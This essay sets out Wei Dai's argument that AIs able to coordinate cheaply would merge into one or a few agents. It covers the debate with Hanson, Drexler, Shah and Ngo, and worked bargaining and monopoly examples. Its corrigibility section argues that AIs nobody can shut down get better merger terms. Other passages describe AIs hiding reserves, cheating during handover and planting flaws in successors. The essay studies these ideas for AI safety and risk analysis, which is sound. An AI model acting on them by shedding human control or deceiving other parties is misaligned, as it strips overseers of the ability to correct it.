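# Wei Dai's argument that cheap coordination between AIs would centralize a world of many AIs

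## What Wei Dai argued and where the argument came from

Advanced AI systems may be able to coordinate with one another far more easily than people can. If so, a world of many independent AIs might not last, because the AIs would gain by combining into a few very large agents, or into one. Wei Dai has argued for versions of this since 2008. Dai is a cryptographer who in 1998 proposed b-money, a form of digital money that the bitcoin paper later cited. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he also released the Crypto++ software library and in 2009 introduced updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice, on the forum LessWrong.

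A few terms recur in the debate. A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, so that one can describe an agent's choices as seeking the highest expected number. *Merging* means that two or more AIs hand their resources to one agent that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. *Coordination cost* is what parties lose in reaching, checking and enforcing agreements to act together. In a *multipolar world*, several independent AIs, firms or states hold power. A *singleton* is a single decision-making agency at the top level of the world, with no rival able to oppose it. An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people shut it down or change it.

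### Trade or merge?

Dai (2008) set out the core of the reasoning in *trade or merge?*, a short message sent on 16 July 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. The message begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but face higher agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and employees serve their own ends instead of the owners'. The merged company therefore has to supervise its staff for as long as it exists.

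Two AIs face the same choice, but Dai thought the balance would come out differently. They could build a third AI that tries to maximize a weighted average of their two utility functions, and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. If the original AIs have utility functions U₁ and U₂, the new one gets

U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that the two have agreed on. (How they would settle on w, and how they would stop each other from cheating during the handover, are hard problems in their own right.) The new AI has no private interests apart from U, so nobody needs to keep supervising it. What remains is a single check, made while the new AI is under construction, that it will in fact pursue the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. That seems plausible: two parties who watch a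 machine go together from parts they have both examined don't have to take each other's word for anything, whereas an AI that is already running could display one program and execute another.

From this Dai concluded, with the qualifier "may", that "any society of AIs will voluntarily merge into a singleton". In his argument, each AI joins because it expects to get more of what it wants, not because another AI conquers it. The resulting singleton maximizes a weighted average of all the AIs' original goals.

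Dai's comparison is sound for two AIs, which would lose less by spending resources once than by spending them forever, provided the one-time amount isn't enormous. The extension to a whole society is less well supported, because Dai gave no separate argument that the last holdouts would join, or that the gains from one more merger would stay large once only a handful of agents were left.

He did think the process might stall with two powers left. Some minds may be unable to merge but able to modify themselves. A group of these could agree that each member will rewrite itself to maximize a common utility function. This would work as well as merging if somebody can verify and enforce the agreement, and Dai suggested a trusted third party for that job. He called the result "voluntary borgification", after the collective mind in *Star Trek*. But when only two such collectives are left, there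 is no third party to trust, so they may be unable to combine.

Dai also had doubts about treating an intelligent mind as a machine for optimizing something, an idea he had argued against before. Some goals, such as answering philosophical questions, don't fit that description well. He replied to his own objection that a mind might satisfy those goals first, and one could then treat its work on the rest as optimization. By September he had found another difficulty, and in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) he described pairs of AIs that would refuse to merge into a standard expected-utility agent.

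### Law as a shelter for people

Dai returned to the subject on LessWrong in the first half of 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019). He states in one sentence his premise that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a greater scale than humans currently can, for example by merging into unified agents with combined utility functions. He doesn't defend this premise, but notes that people had discussed it since at least 2009 and moves on to two consequences he thought they had missed.

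One of them concerns the economist Robin Hanson, who had proposed that people look to law for protection from powerful machines. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law To Values*, reported that most of his undergraduates wanted future robots to be weak and to stay below them in status. At a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit, two dozen experts were more relaxed about powerful robots but mostly agreed that it was very important for robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the big picture. He argued that somebody who has to leave their country looks for a place where they can sell their skills, buy good things cheaply and not worry much about theft or violence. They don't look for a nation of short, stupid and sickly people, or choose by reading a survey of national values.

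Hanson applied the same test to robots. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, since such robots make good trading partners. Later, when robots are far ahead, people will be more like retirees choosing a country, with few skills to offer and concerned mostly with whether the locals respect their property. The universe would be so rich by then, Hanson wrote, that even our "retirement income" should buy a comfortable place in it, if not a central one.

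This argument is better than it may sound, but as Hanson says openly, it depends on the robots using the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with us. He doesn't explain why a shared law would protect anyone. Presumably he thinks robots that rely on property law in their own dealings would hesitate to damage it, and that seizing humans' savings would set a precedent that every robot has reason to fear.

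Dai challenged that condition in his reply. He argued that if AIs can merge their utility functions, or do something similar, they have no disputes to settle with each other and so "no reason to use laws" to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same laws they use with people. Humans then couldn't rely on those laws for protection. To the extent that AIs have this ability, Dai concluded, trying to preserve our present legal institutions into the AI era would probably be futile. He added separately, in brackets, that even a successful retirement would probably mean "astronomical waste", because most of the value that people could have realized in the universe would be lost.

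I think Dai's argument removes one reason for AIs to keep a law that protects people, the reason Hanson relied on.

Other reasons may remain. One blogger who had doubted Hanson came to partly agree with him in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*. The post starts from the point that a powerful creature gains by taking someone's property only if the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever its owner would have produced with it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a legal case that doesn't obviously depend on how AIs treat each other. They use game-theoretic models to argue that today's law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, and that giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property would reduce the danger. Because their case is about law between people and AIs, Dai's objection affects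 it only indirectly, by changing who people would be making contracts with.

If the merging stops at two blocs, as Dai's 2008 message allows, the blocs still need some way to keep the peace. But that might look more like a treaty between great powers than like property law, and such a treaty could easily leave out human pensioners. One commenter under Hanson's post argued that fair markets might exist if AIs are plentiful and compete with one another, but not under a singleton, so any law worth having must include effective ways to prevent centralized power.

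If the AIs merge completely, the resulting singleton maximizes a weighted sum of its members' goals. It will look after humans if enough of those members cared about humans, and otherwise has no built-in reason to. The outcome for people therefore depends on the AIs' values, which Hanson had wanted to put second. In *Chalmers Reply #2* he argued that proving AIs and all their successors will keep benign values would take very strict controls, and that enforcing contracts is easier and safer. Dai's argument makes enforcing contracts look less dependable without making the values problem any easier.

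### Why a corrigible AI would find it hard to merge

The other consequence in the 2019 post concerns AI safety methods. Many researchers want methods that keep an AI competitive, since developers may abandon a safe design that loses to unsafe ones. Dai argues that the ability to coordinate with other AIs is probably an important part of being competitive, so a method that preserves competitiveness must preserve that ability. His example is corrigibility, which he defines broadly as a human's ability to shut down or change the AI *and its successors and subagents*, and the inclusion of successors is the part that matters most to his argument.

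Suppose AI A is corrigible to a person, Alice, and AI B is not corrigible to anyone. The two AIs consider building a merged agent, C.

1. C would take over A's resources and carry on A's goals, which makes it A's successor. If A is to stay corrigible in Dai's sense, Alice must be able to shut C down or change it.
2. C would also hold everything that B used to own. If Alice can change C, she can delete B's goals from it the day after the merger, and B has no assets left with which to object.
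3. B therefore has reason to insist that nobody can change C.
4. If A accepts this, it has handed its resources to an agent that Alice can't stop, which is what corrigibility was supposed to rule out.

So no version of C suits both parties. The same problem arises if B is corrigible to a different person, Bob, because Alice and Bob would each be able to shut down an AI that held the other's property. Dai wrote that corrigibility would "seemingly make it impossible" for such AIs to merge.

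"Impossible" is too strong, though the risk that Alice later rewrites C does seem to make merging harder. B might accept that risk if it expected to gain enough. Say B expects 100 units of what it wants on its own and 120 inside the merged agent, with a probability p that Alice later rewrites C and leaves B with nothing. B still gains from merging if 120 × (1 − p) is more than 100, which holds when p is below one in six. A trustworthy Alice could therefore find partners for her AI, but an AI that nobody controls could offer a p close to zero and would get better terms.

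Alice could also agree to give up her switch. Corrigibility allows a person to approve a merger, but she would have no control afterward, so the safety method would end just as the stakes rose. Or the two sides could design C so that Alice's switch affects only the share that came from A. That would protect B, but C would then be closer to a partnership with an exit clause than to a single agent, and it would need much of the bargaining and monitoring that merging was meant to avoid.

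Dai's wording allows an exception for AIs that all answer to the same person, since he speaks of an AI that is not corrigible, "or not corrigible in the same way". He relies on this case in the sequel, where copies of one AI that are all corrigible to a single person can work together easily without merging. The problem is therefore worst for a world in which many people each control their own AI, which is the arrangement many would hope for.

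Nobody knows yet how much the handicap matters. It matters little if corrigible AIs can get most of the benefits of cooperation through ordinary contracts. But if merging is very valuable, and there are enough AIs without an off switch to merge with one another, the corrigible ones fall behind. Dai said he had raised the concern several times in earlier comments, as a reason for pessimism about specific safety approaches, and that he wasn't sure whether others had noticed it or agreed.

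### What the post left out, and how people received it

The whole argument combines three texts, written over eleven years and resting on somewhat different premises. The singleton appears in the 2008 message; Dai does not say in the 2019 post that a multipolar world would collapse into one. He also does not mention Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) in that post. CAIS is Eric Drexler's model in which general intelligence comes from many AI services, each doing bounded tasks, rather than from one agent. It comes up in the discussion under the June sequel, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), where Dai told the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that he expected competitive pressure to push the world from CAIS towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a single agent able to do any intellectual task a person can.

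Two people nominated the post for LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2019. One praised its point about competitiveness and coordination and also nominated the sequel. The other thought the write-up could be better, but said they had brought up its central point many times in arguments about how fast AI will advance and what could go wrong. The *2019 Review* results cover 88 voters and 116 posts, and neither the post nor its sequel is among the top 15 chosen by users with a high reputation score on the site.

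In February 2023, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* described good coordination between AIs as a common assumption in AI risk scenarios, with little to justify it. Dai replied that AIs could jointly build successors with compromise values even if they had no explicit utility functions.

Dai was still raising the issue in November 2025, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of AI risks he had spent years trying to get others to see. The title refers to a distinction he drew in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, which defines illegible problems as those that are obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot for many people, including key decision makers. Under strategy, he lists "high coordination ability leading to increased economy of scale and concentration of resources/power". This wording is closer to the sequel's than to the original post's. The list puts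 corrigibility in a separate entry, under problems with specific alignment ideas, and leaves out the dispute with Hanson about law. Dai wrote that it was hard not to feel some hopelessness about making all of these problems legible to the people who matter, and that future AI advisors might be one source of hope.

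## Theory: how two AIs could merge and what could stop them

Dai's 2008 message left open how two AIs would settle on the weight w, and how they would keep each other honest during the handover. Later discussions on LessWrong filled in some of the detail. One commenter pictured a merger between two AIs, A and B, in four steps:

1. A and B bargain over the design of a joint AI, including its goal.
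2. They build it at a site that both can monitor.
3. They transfer their resources to it gradually.
4. Both original AIs shut down, and the new one pursues the combined goal.

In the simplest version, the combined goal is Dai's weighted average, U = w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B. The gradual transfer limits what either side can lose, since A can stop transferring resources as soon as B does. The commenter thought the AIs could design the process so that any deviation by one would help the other, in which case neither would have to prove that it is honest or rational. Someone else objected that an AI could gain by cheating at the last step, staying on while the other shuts down. Presumably the old AIs own nothing by then, so the survivor would have nothing to fight with, but this holds only if neither has kept a hidden reserve.

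### A worked example

Suppose A and B both want the same 100 units of some resource. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, and the war destroys 20 units, so the winner takes 80. Suppose also that each AI values its share at the square root of the number of units, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. War is then worth 0.6 × √80 ≈ 5.37 to A, the same as owning 28.8 units for certain. For B, war is worth 0.4 × √80 ≈ 3.58, the same as 12.8 certain units. Many splits of the 100 units give A more than 28.8 and B more than 12.8, and both AIs would prefer any of these to war.

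If x is A's share, the merged agent maximizes w√x + (1 − w)√(100 − x). The best division satisfies x/(100 − x) = (w/(1 − w))², which gives the middle column below. The right-hand column shows the result if both AIs value shares linearly, so that every unit is worth the same.

| Weight on A's goal | A's share, square-root values | A's share, linear values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | about 31 | 0 |
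| 0.5 | 50 | all splits tie |
| 0.6 | about 69 | 100 |
| 0.7 | about 84 | 100 |

With square-root values, any weight on A's values between about 0.39 and 0.72 leaves both AIs better off than war. With linear values, war is worth 48 units to A and 32 to B, so both would accept any split that gives A between 48 and 68. But no weight reliably produces such a split. The merged agent gives everything to the AI whose values have more weight, and the other AI would rather fight. If both weights are exactly 0.5, the merged agent is indifferent between all splits.

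The two AIs could get around this by writing a fixed split into the design or by holding a lottery. The LessWrong user cousin_it proposed a general form of the lottery, in which the parties bargain over a probability distribution and a single random draw from it sets the weight. In the linear case, a lottery with a 58% chance of weight 0.6 and a 42% chance of weight 0.4 gives A an expected 58 units and B an expected 42, which both prefer to war. The draw should happen in front of both parties before the new AI takes control of anything, because the loser will want to draw again.

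### Does the joint goal have to be a weighted sum?

A commenter under Dai's 2019 post doubted that two AIs would agree on a weighted sum. If one goal turned out to be much easier to achieve than the other, the merged agent would ignore the harder one. Which goal was easier might depend on chance, so the AIs couldn't always correct for this by adjusting w in advance. Dai pointed to Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who had argued for merged utility functions of this form, with an added rule for breaking ties.

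Armstrong's argument rests on a theorem, which the LessWrong post *A fungibility theorem* restates. A policy here is a plan for what to do in every situation. It is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does better for one party without doing worse for another. If the parties can randomize between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities, with no negative weights.

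We can plot each policy as a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. Randomizing between policies fills in the gaps, so the points form a shape without dents. At any point on its upper-right edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights. If the edge is straight, the line touches a whole stretch of it, and all the policies on that stretch tie. This happens with linear values, which is why Armstrong needed a tie-breaker.

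The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but doesn't show how to choose them. Commenters under *A fungibility theorem* argued that the two utility functions alone don't determine the weights. Their example was the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. With square-root values, this rule gives A about 59 of the 100 units, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.55 for A. If war would destroy all 100 units instead of 20, the rule gives each side 50 and A's weight falls to 0.5, although neither AI's values have changed. One commenter complained that the parties would then be making the real decision outside the merged agent and adding a utility maximizer at the end to repeat it.

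That complaint seems right, but it doesn't weaken Dai's claim about centralization much, because two AIs that reach a deal by some other rule and build one agent to carry it out have still merged. The commenter who first doubted the weighted sum also said they would no longer be surprised if some acceptable weight existed for AIs with the same prior beliefs and unlimited ability to reason.

### Choosing a deal and keeping it

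Cousin_it divided every conflict into bargaining, where the parties decide which Pareto-optimal outcome to aim for, and enforcement, which ensures they reach it without cheating. Cousin_it thought AIs would find enforcement easy enough but bargaining hard, mainly because nobody has found a clean way to tell bargaining from extortion.

Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger obstacle, at least among people. Large companies suffer from shirking, infighting and red tape, and everyone would gain from an agreement to stop, but nobody can enforce one. Universities reward researchers for publishing papers because that is easy to check, while a promise to reward work on the most important problems is hard to check. Cousin_it offered counterexamples, including two children fighting over a toy and a married couple arguing about the dishes, and then suggested that wars happen only when the two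 sides lack common knowledge of who would win. If they had it, they could agree on the likely result without fighting.

Dai answered with a case where both sides know the odds. Country A has a 0.9 probability of conquering country B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the ten faces. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will go to war anyway after losing the roll. B's chance of being taken over is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B is worse off than if it had refused to roll. Paying B to surrender doesn't work either, because A could seize the payment afterward.

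This is a good argument that knowing the odds is not enough. It also makes merging look more useful than an ordinary treaty, because after a complete merger there is no separate A left to break the deal.

Even if agreements were easy to enforce, bargaining could still use up resources. In the linear case, suppose the two AIs split the 20 units saved by avoiding war equally, which gives A 58. If A first builds weapons that raise its chance of winning to 0.7, its share rises to 66. A would therefore be willing to spend up to 8 units on weapons it never expects to use, and B has the same incentive. A participant in the earlier discussion raised this worry about an arms race. The reply was that the AIs would predict the race and the resources it would use up, and account for both in the bargain. That could work once they are talking, but it is less convincing for the period before they meet,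 when each can still improve its position.

Hidden strengths cause a similar problem. Suppose A has a secret advantage in war and wants a larger share because of it, but revealing the secret would destroy the advantage. B could commit itself to giving A a larger share if a check they both agree on confirms the claim, for example by building that commitment into a successor while A watches. But a skeptic pointed out that B would then have to expose its own secrets to prove the commitment, and that A reveals something just by mentioning that it has an advantage. Before they could start, the two might need a neutral arbiter with control over all the relevant resources, which would already be close to a merged AI.

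### AIs without explicit utility functions

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether AIs would have utility functions to combine. He argued that even an AI that behaves like a utility maximizer might encode its goals inside a neural network, in a form that is hard to write down. Dai replied that he had expected this objection and had offered merged utility functions only as an example. He argued that the AIs wouldn't need to formalize their goals. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode those goals and train a new AI on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He conceded that they would probably still have to look inside the networks to agree on the weights.

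This proposal assumes that the part of a network that encodes its goals can be separated from the rest. Dai expected competition to favor AIs with separable goals, and he saw no reason why some of them couldn't be nearly as intelligent as other AIs. Merging could also fail if two networks represent the world so differently that one's goal component can't process the other's inputs, a problem Dai didn't address.

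By 2023 Dai had two ways of extending the argument. He thought AIs that repeatedly improve themselves would probably end up with a utility function, or some other stable and explicit representation of their values, because it would protect them from manipulation and from gradual drift in their goals. The other route was the jointly built successor, which needs no utility function. He thought building one would be much easier and cheaper for AIs than the nearest human equivalent, which is perhaps raising children together. In the 2019 thread somebody had already brought up children, and Dai had replied that people hand over their resources to them as late as possible, whereas his AIs would do so as early as possible. (Another commenter mentioned noble families, who often arranged marriages to avoid costly conflicts.)

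Dai added that AIs with simple values, such as one whose only goal is to make paperclips, would have an advantage on both routes, which seemed to him like bad news. If he is right, the AIs that can merge most easily are also among the least likely to care about anything people value.

There is now some evidence on whether language models have consistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) analyzed models' choices across diverse scenarios and tested whether a single utility function could account for them. A model that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X fails this kind of test, because no numbers assigned to X, Y and Z can reproduce those choices. The paper found that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

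This weakens Ngo's objection somewhat, since it suggests that capable AIs may come to resemble utility maximizers without anyone designing them that way. It doesn't show that an AI's goals are stored in a separate part of its network that someone could extract and average with another AI's. Two AIs might be able to merge using utility functions estimated from each other's choices, but then each would have a reason to choose strategically while the other was watching.

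Ngo had two other objections. People have bodies, which makes it hard to hide from a government or act anonymously, so others can punish those who break agreements. Code that can copy itself anywhere might break an agreement and escape. AIs may also differ in their goals and ways of thinking far more than people do, and so find each other harder to predict. Dai answered these objections indirectly, by pointing to his general argument that designers will find, or competition will select for, minds that coordinate well.

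The possibility of copies matters for the last two steps of the merger. If A has transferred everything it owns, a stray copy of A is poor and fairly harmless. But to know that the copy is poor, B would need to check every place where A might have left money, computing power or instructions, and it can't do that by inspecting the building site.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, raised a related worry about parties that can't design a merged agent from scratch and have to build it from their existing agents. Such a merger often gives one party power over the other, and that party then has little reason to keep serving the other's goals. The parties may therefore prefer to each keep some power and accept the inefficiency, as countries accept the waste of democratic competition in return for trust.

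### When the AIs disagree about facts

So far A and B have differed only in what they want. If they also have different beliefs, a weighted sum with fixed weights can leave both of them worse off than they need to be. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will look at a cake and then either cut it in half or give it all to one of them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green.

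If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet. But a robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't follow this policy, because its choice doesn't depend on the color. It gives the whole cake to Bob if the weight on Alice's utility is below one third, cuts it in half if the weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives it all to Alice if the weight is above two thirds.

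Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent uses each party's own beliefs to judge how good an action is for that party. The agent also multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the agent has since observed. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives rain a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.4. If it rains, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.4, or 2 to 1 in A's favor. If it stays dry, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.6, or 3 to 1 in B's favor. When the parties share the same beliefs, these factors cancel and their relative weights stay fixed.

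The result makes merging more attractive at the start, since each party expects to win the bets. But over time, control of the merged agent shifts to whichever party predicted better. An AI that cared about people but forecast badly could lose almost all its share of control, which makes it less secure to hope that a singleton would look after people because some of its members had cared about them.

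The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noted that this rule gives a large advantage to any party that is better at predicting what the system will observe. Parties who don't fully know each other's beliefs might therefore want to trade some control for information, but it is unclear how they would do that in practice. Critch and Russell avoid the problem by assuming that each party knows the other's beliefs and doesn't want to revise its own further. Cousin_it expected AIs to eventually agree on all questions of fact, which would leave them nothing to bet on.

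When a commenter raised Critch's result under the 2019 post, citing the earlier paper *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Dai replied that one could set the issue aside. He argued that if AIs can merge, they will use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that two AIs using such a procedure would merge into another AI of the same kind. Theorists already look for procedures closed under self-modification, which an AI would not want to replace. Dai suspected that updateless decision theory might already be closed under merging, leaving aside uncertainty about logical and mathematical facts, but he said he hadn't spent much time on the question.

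Another part of Critch and Russell's proof makes his suspicion plausible. An agent that chooses its whole policy at the outset can keep the weights fixed, as long as it calculates each party's expected utility from that party's own starting beliefs. The weights shift only when one describes the same policy step by step, as observations come in. An updateless agent chooses its policy from the starting point anyway, so it would settle the bets without a special rule. But it would still have to carry two sets of beliefs, and Dai didn't explain how.

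### Can an AI trust the code it sees?

Most of these schemes depend on one AI being able to check what another really is. An AI can show others its source code and complete memory, and they could even run simulations of it, while people can offer only stories and unreliable recollections. A commenter under Dai's post therefore expected trust among AIs to be more accurate. Another objected that an AI could show whatever code would make its partner act as it wished. An AI that believes any code it sees is easy to exploit, and one that always reveals its true code may be exploitable too.

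Joint construction avoids part of this problem, as Dai saw in 2008. How much the two parties learn by watching depends on what they are building. If the new AI's goal is written in readable code, they can check it line by line. If the new AI is a neural network, the program is short, and the behavior comes from a huge number of values set during training. A and B could both approve the training data and watch every step, and still get a successor with goals that neither intended. They would face the same alignment problem with their successor that people face with them, though perhaps with better tools. The more capable of the two might also plant a weakness that the other couldn't find.

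Dai expected advanced AIs to be very good at cheating people. He saw no reason they would be better at cheating one another than people are at cheating one another, since they would also be better at detecting and preventing it. Another commenter wasn't sure that the ability to detect deception grows faster than the ability to deceive. If the two grow at the same pace, AIs would trust one another's word about as much as people do now, and Dai's argument requires more trust than that. Detection probably has the best chance of outpacing deception when the AIs watch a successor being built, because they can agree in advance on a design that is easy to check. But neither can control what the other has hidden elsewhere.

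## Economics: from many AI services to one controlling system

All of these merging schemes start from AIs that have lasting goals and own resources. In 2019 Eric Drexler described a future in which even very capable AI systems might have neither. His model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), builds on how AI research already works. Researchers pick a problem, define what counts as a good solution, and run an optimization method until they have a system that does the task. Drexler called such a system a service if it delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would qualify as a service, even though it would need to know a lot about history and engineering.

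As AI takes over more of this research, some services will build other services. When somebody needs a new task done, these builder services can train a new system or combine existing ones. Together, the services could then do anything an AGI could do and keep improving AI technology, without any single system rewriting itself.

### Why many services need not act as one agent

Drexler thought people were too quick to treat a group of rational AIs as a single agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a system whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. But some systems meet the conditions trivially. A system that acts only once can't make inconsistent choices, and a translation program has no goals for what happens next year. Even if every service in a group meets the conditions, the group need not maximize anything. There is no standard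 way to add up the utilities of different agents, and in many games rational players reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another possible outcome.

Customers can benefit from this lack of unity by asking one service for a plan and a rival service to criticize it, which they couldn't do if the two were really a single agent. Drexler also thought designers could prevent collusion, because a fixed function can't negotiate or adjust its behavior to suit another system's purpose.

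This is a good but incomplete answer to Dai's 2008 message. The AIs in that message merge because each expects to get more of what it wants, and an AI translator that wants nothing has no reason to join. But the people and companies that own the services do want things, and if central control is profitable, they can put the services under one system themselves.

Drexler thought building an AGI wouldn't be profitable, because people value AI for particular results, such as a spacecraft design or a proof, and no single task needs every skill. An economy needs a way to add new skills, and services that build other services already provide one. An AGI would have to do the same work inside one opaque system that modifies itself, where engineers would find it harder to test parts separately or compare rival versions. Drexler also thought that AGI, unlike CAIS, would require conceptual breakthroughs.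 He still expected somebody to build it unless others actively prevented them, since advanced services would make it easier and many people want to. He hoped security services would by then be strong enough to contain it.

### Connecting a planner to an executor

Dai questioned this hope in January 2019, in a discussion of CAIS on the Alignment Forum. That hope requires a period in which responsible people have superhuman services and nobody yet has an AGI, and Dai didn't see where such a period would come from. Somebody could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give the pair internet access so that they could call on other services.

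Rohin Shah, who was explaining Drexler's position but didn't fully agree with it, suggested that such a combination might not be dangerous in the usual way. A planner that thinks for an hour and an executor that takes the next step are both bounded. Together they would be generally intelligent, he said, but they wouldn't develop the subgoals that worry safety researchers, such as deceiving people who might interfere. Dai asked what would happen if someone requested a plan to cure cancer. The planner could produce one that kills everybody, and a time limit wouldn't rule that out. If the planner avoids such plans because its designers made it corrigible, its corrigibility matters much more than the fact that it is a service.

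Shah agreed that he had put it wrongly and that the dangerous subgoals would be in the plan, not in the service that wrote it. He thought this was easier to deal with because people could look at a plan before running it. Dai had already imagined a hurried builder who drops the human-readable format and optimizes the plans for machines. Shah later added that Drexler probably wouldn't call the combination an AGI agent, because nobody had trained the whole system towards one goal. He accepted that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

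Dai made the stronger argument in this exchange, though Shah's point about reading plans matters for safety. The label makes little difference to centralization, because whoever controls a planner that directs thousands of services also controls what those services do.

Shah expected services to lose ground for a different reason. He thought that with enough data and computing power, an integrated system would outperform modular parts on any particular task. Drexler replied that skills like organic synthesis and ancient Greek have few direct links, so there is little to gain from integrating them closely.

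### A company staffed by copies

In June 2019 Dai gave an economic reason to expect one system to replace many. Many industries have economies of scale, which make larger organizations cheaper or more productive per unit than smaller ones. For example, a firm that spends $1 billion designing a chip spends less per customer if it has a million customers than if it has a thousand. But firms tend to stop growing at a certain size, which Dai explained by coordination costs. Among people, these costs grow faster than headcount. Ten people form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950. Firms don't need every pair to talk, but avoiding this requires managers, who then need managers of their own.

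Much of this is the agency cost that Dai described in 2008, which arises from a *principal-agent problem*. For example, an employee hides a mistake, and the boss pays for audits to find it. If every worker were instead a copy of one AGI, and all the copies were *intent-aligned* to the chief executive (trying to do what that person wants), no copy would have a career of its own to protect, so the others could ask it what it knows. Dai concluded that such a company would avoid almost all the coordination costs that come from differing values, and could grow much bigger. Looking only at output, he saw no reason why one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. This argument doesn't require the AIs to have utility functions or to merge them.

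A commenter noticed that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made many of the same points in his book on superintelligence, including that an AI would have no disgruntled employees for its competitors to poach. Dai recalled an earlier paper by Carl Shulman about emulated human brains. He thought AGI would allow larger organizations than emulations would, because copies of an AGI can specialize and probably keep the same values, while a firm that picks the best emulated person for each job ends up with workers who have different values.

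The argument depends heavily on that "probably". If the copies share a hidden flaw in their goals, they will cooperate perfectly on something other than what the chief executive wants.

### Two monopolies in a chain

Dai listed, among the gains from size, that monopolies in different industries waste less once they merge. Suppose a supplier is the only maker of a part, and an assembler is the only firm that turns the part into a finished product. Production costs nothing, and demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price of the product and Q is the number sold.

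If the supplier charges w for each part, the assembler earns (100 − Q − w)Q, which is largest when Q = (100 − w)/2. The supplier can work this out, so it charges 50, the value of w that maximizes its profit, w(100 − w)/2. The assembler then sells 25 units at a price of 75. After a merger, the firm transfers the part internally at its true cost of zero and maximizes (100 − Q)Q.

| | Separate firms | Merged firm |
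| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 75 | 50 |
| Quantity sold | 25 | 50 |
| Joint profit | 1,875 | 2,500 |
| Buyers' gain | 312.5 | 1,250 |

The last row shows the total amount buyers would have been willing to pay beyond what they paid. Buyers and firms both gain from the merger because separate firms each add a markup and ignore the sales the other loses as a result. Human firms can merge for the same reason, but they then face the cost of running a bigger company, which AGI workers would make low.

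The merged firm still charges too much. At a price of zero, buyers would take 100 units and the total gain would be 5,000 instead of 3,750. Dai noted that a monopolist could avoid this loss by charging each buyer a penny less than the product is worth to them, but buyers won't reveal that figure. He thought all such inefficiencies would disappear if a single AGI controlled the economy. That seems too strong while people are still the customers, because they would still have just as much reason to understate what they would pay. The example also depends on the firms being in the same supply chain. If they sold rival products, a merger would normally raise prices.

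### Would competition push the world from services to AGI?

Shah found the argument compelling for human-level AGI that people can align. But he told Dai that it doesn't seem to hold for CAIS, where developers optimize each service for its own task and there would likely be principal-agent problems between services. Dai agreed, and took this as another reason to expect "a strong competitive pressure to move from CAIS to AGI". Shah thought that was reasonable, but said it didn't address what he considered the main argument for CAIS, that services seem easier to build. Dai replied that Drexler had also claimed that self-modifying agents would lose their usefulness. Dai expected such an agent to improve faster than a group of services with the same resources, because it could research how to improve itself without principal-agent problems.

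Shah may have conceded too much at the start. A translation program has no interests of its own to hide, and if one company owns all the services, its employees' old reasons for deceiving each other no longer apply. Problems can still arise, for example if developers train a design service to pass tests and it learns to exploit weaknesses in the testing service. But people would have caused that problem by setting the wrong objectives, and they might be able to fix it without replacing all the services with one agent.

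Shah also doubted that differing values were the main problem in large organizations. At the large companies where he had worked, he hadn't felt at odds with the company's aims, but its plan was too big and complex to understand easily. Communicating such a plan would take a lot of effort even if the workers were perfectly aligned.

Dai replied with an idea from Robin Hanson. A merged company can let each division run like a separate firm, with a chief executive who steps in only in the rare cases where coordination adds value. If the managers are fully aligned, merging should then add no communication overhead and still bring some gains. Shah pointed out that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the company would lose the information it gets from seeing which firms succeed. Dai answered that it could keep separate accounts and close a division that loses money. This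 works less well if each division has become a monopoly, as Shah had been imagining, because the company then has nothing to compare it with.

By the end, Shah was more convinced that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than the other costs. Dai was a little less sure than his post suggests, because Hanson had said that coordination can be quite poor even when values match perfectly. Dai couldn't find where Hanson had listed the other causes of poor coordination, and Hanson didn't answer when Dai asked.

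### Antitrust law and rivalry between countries

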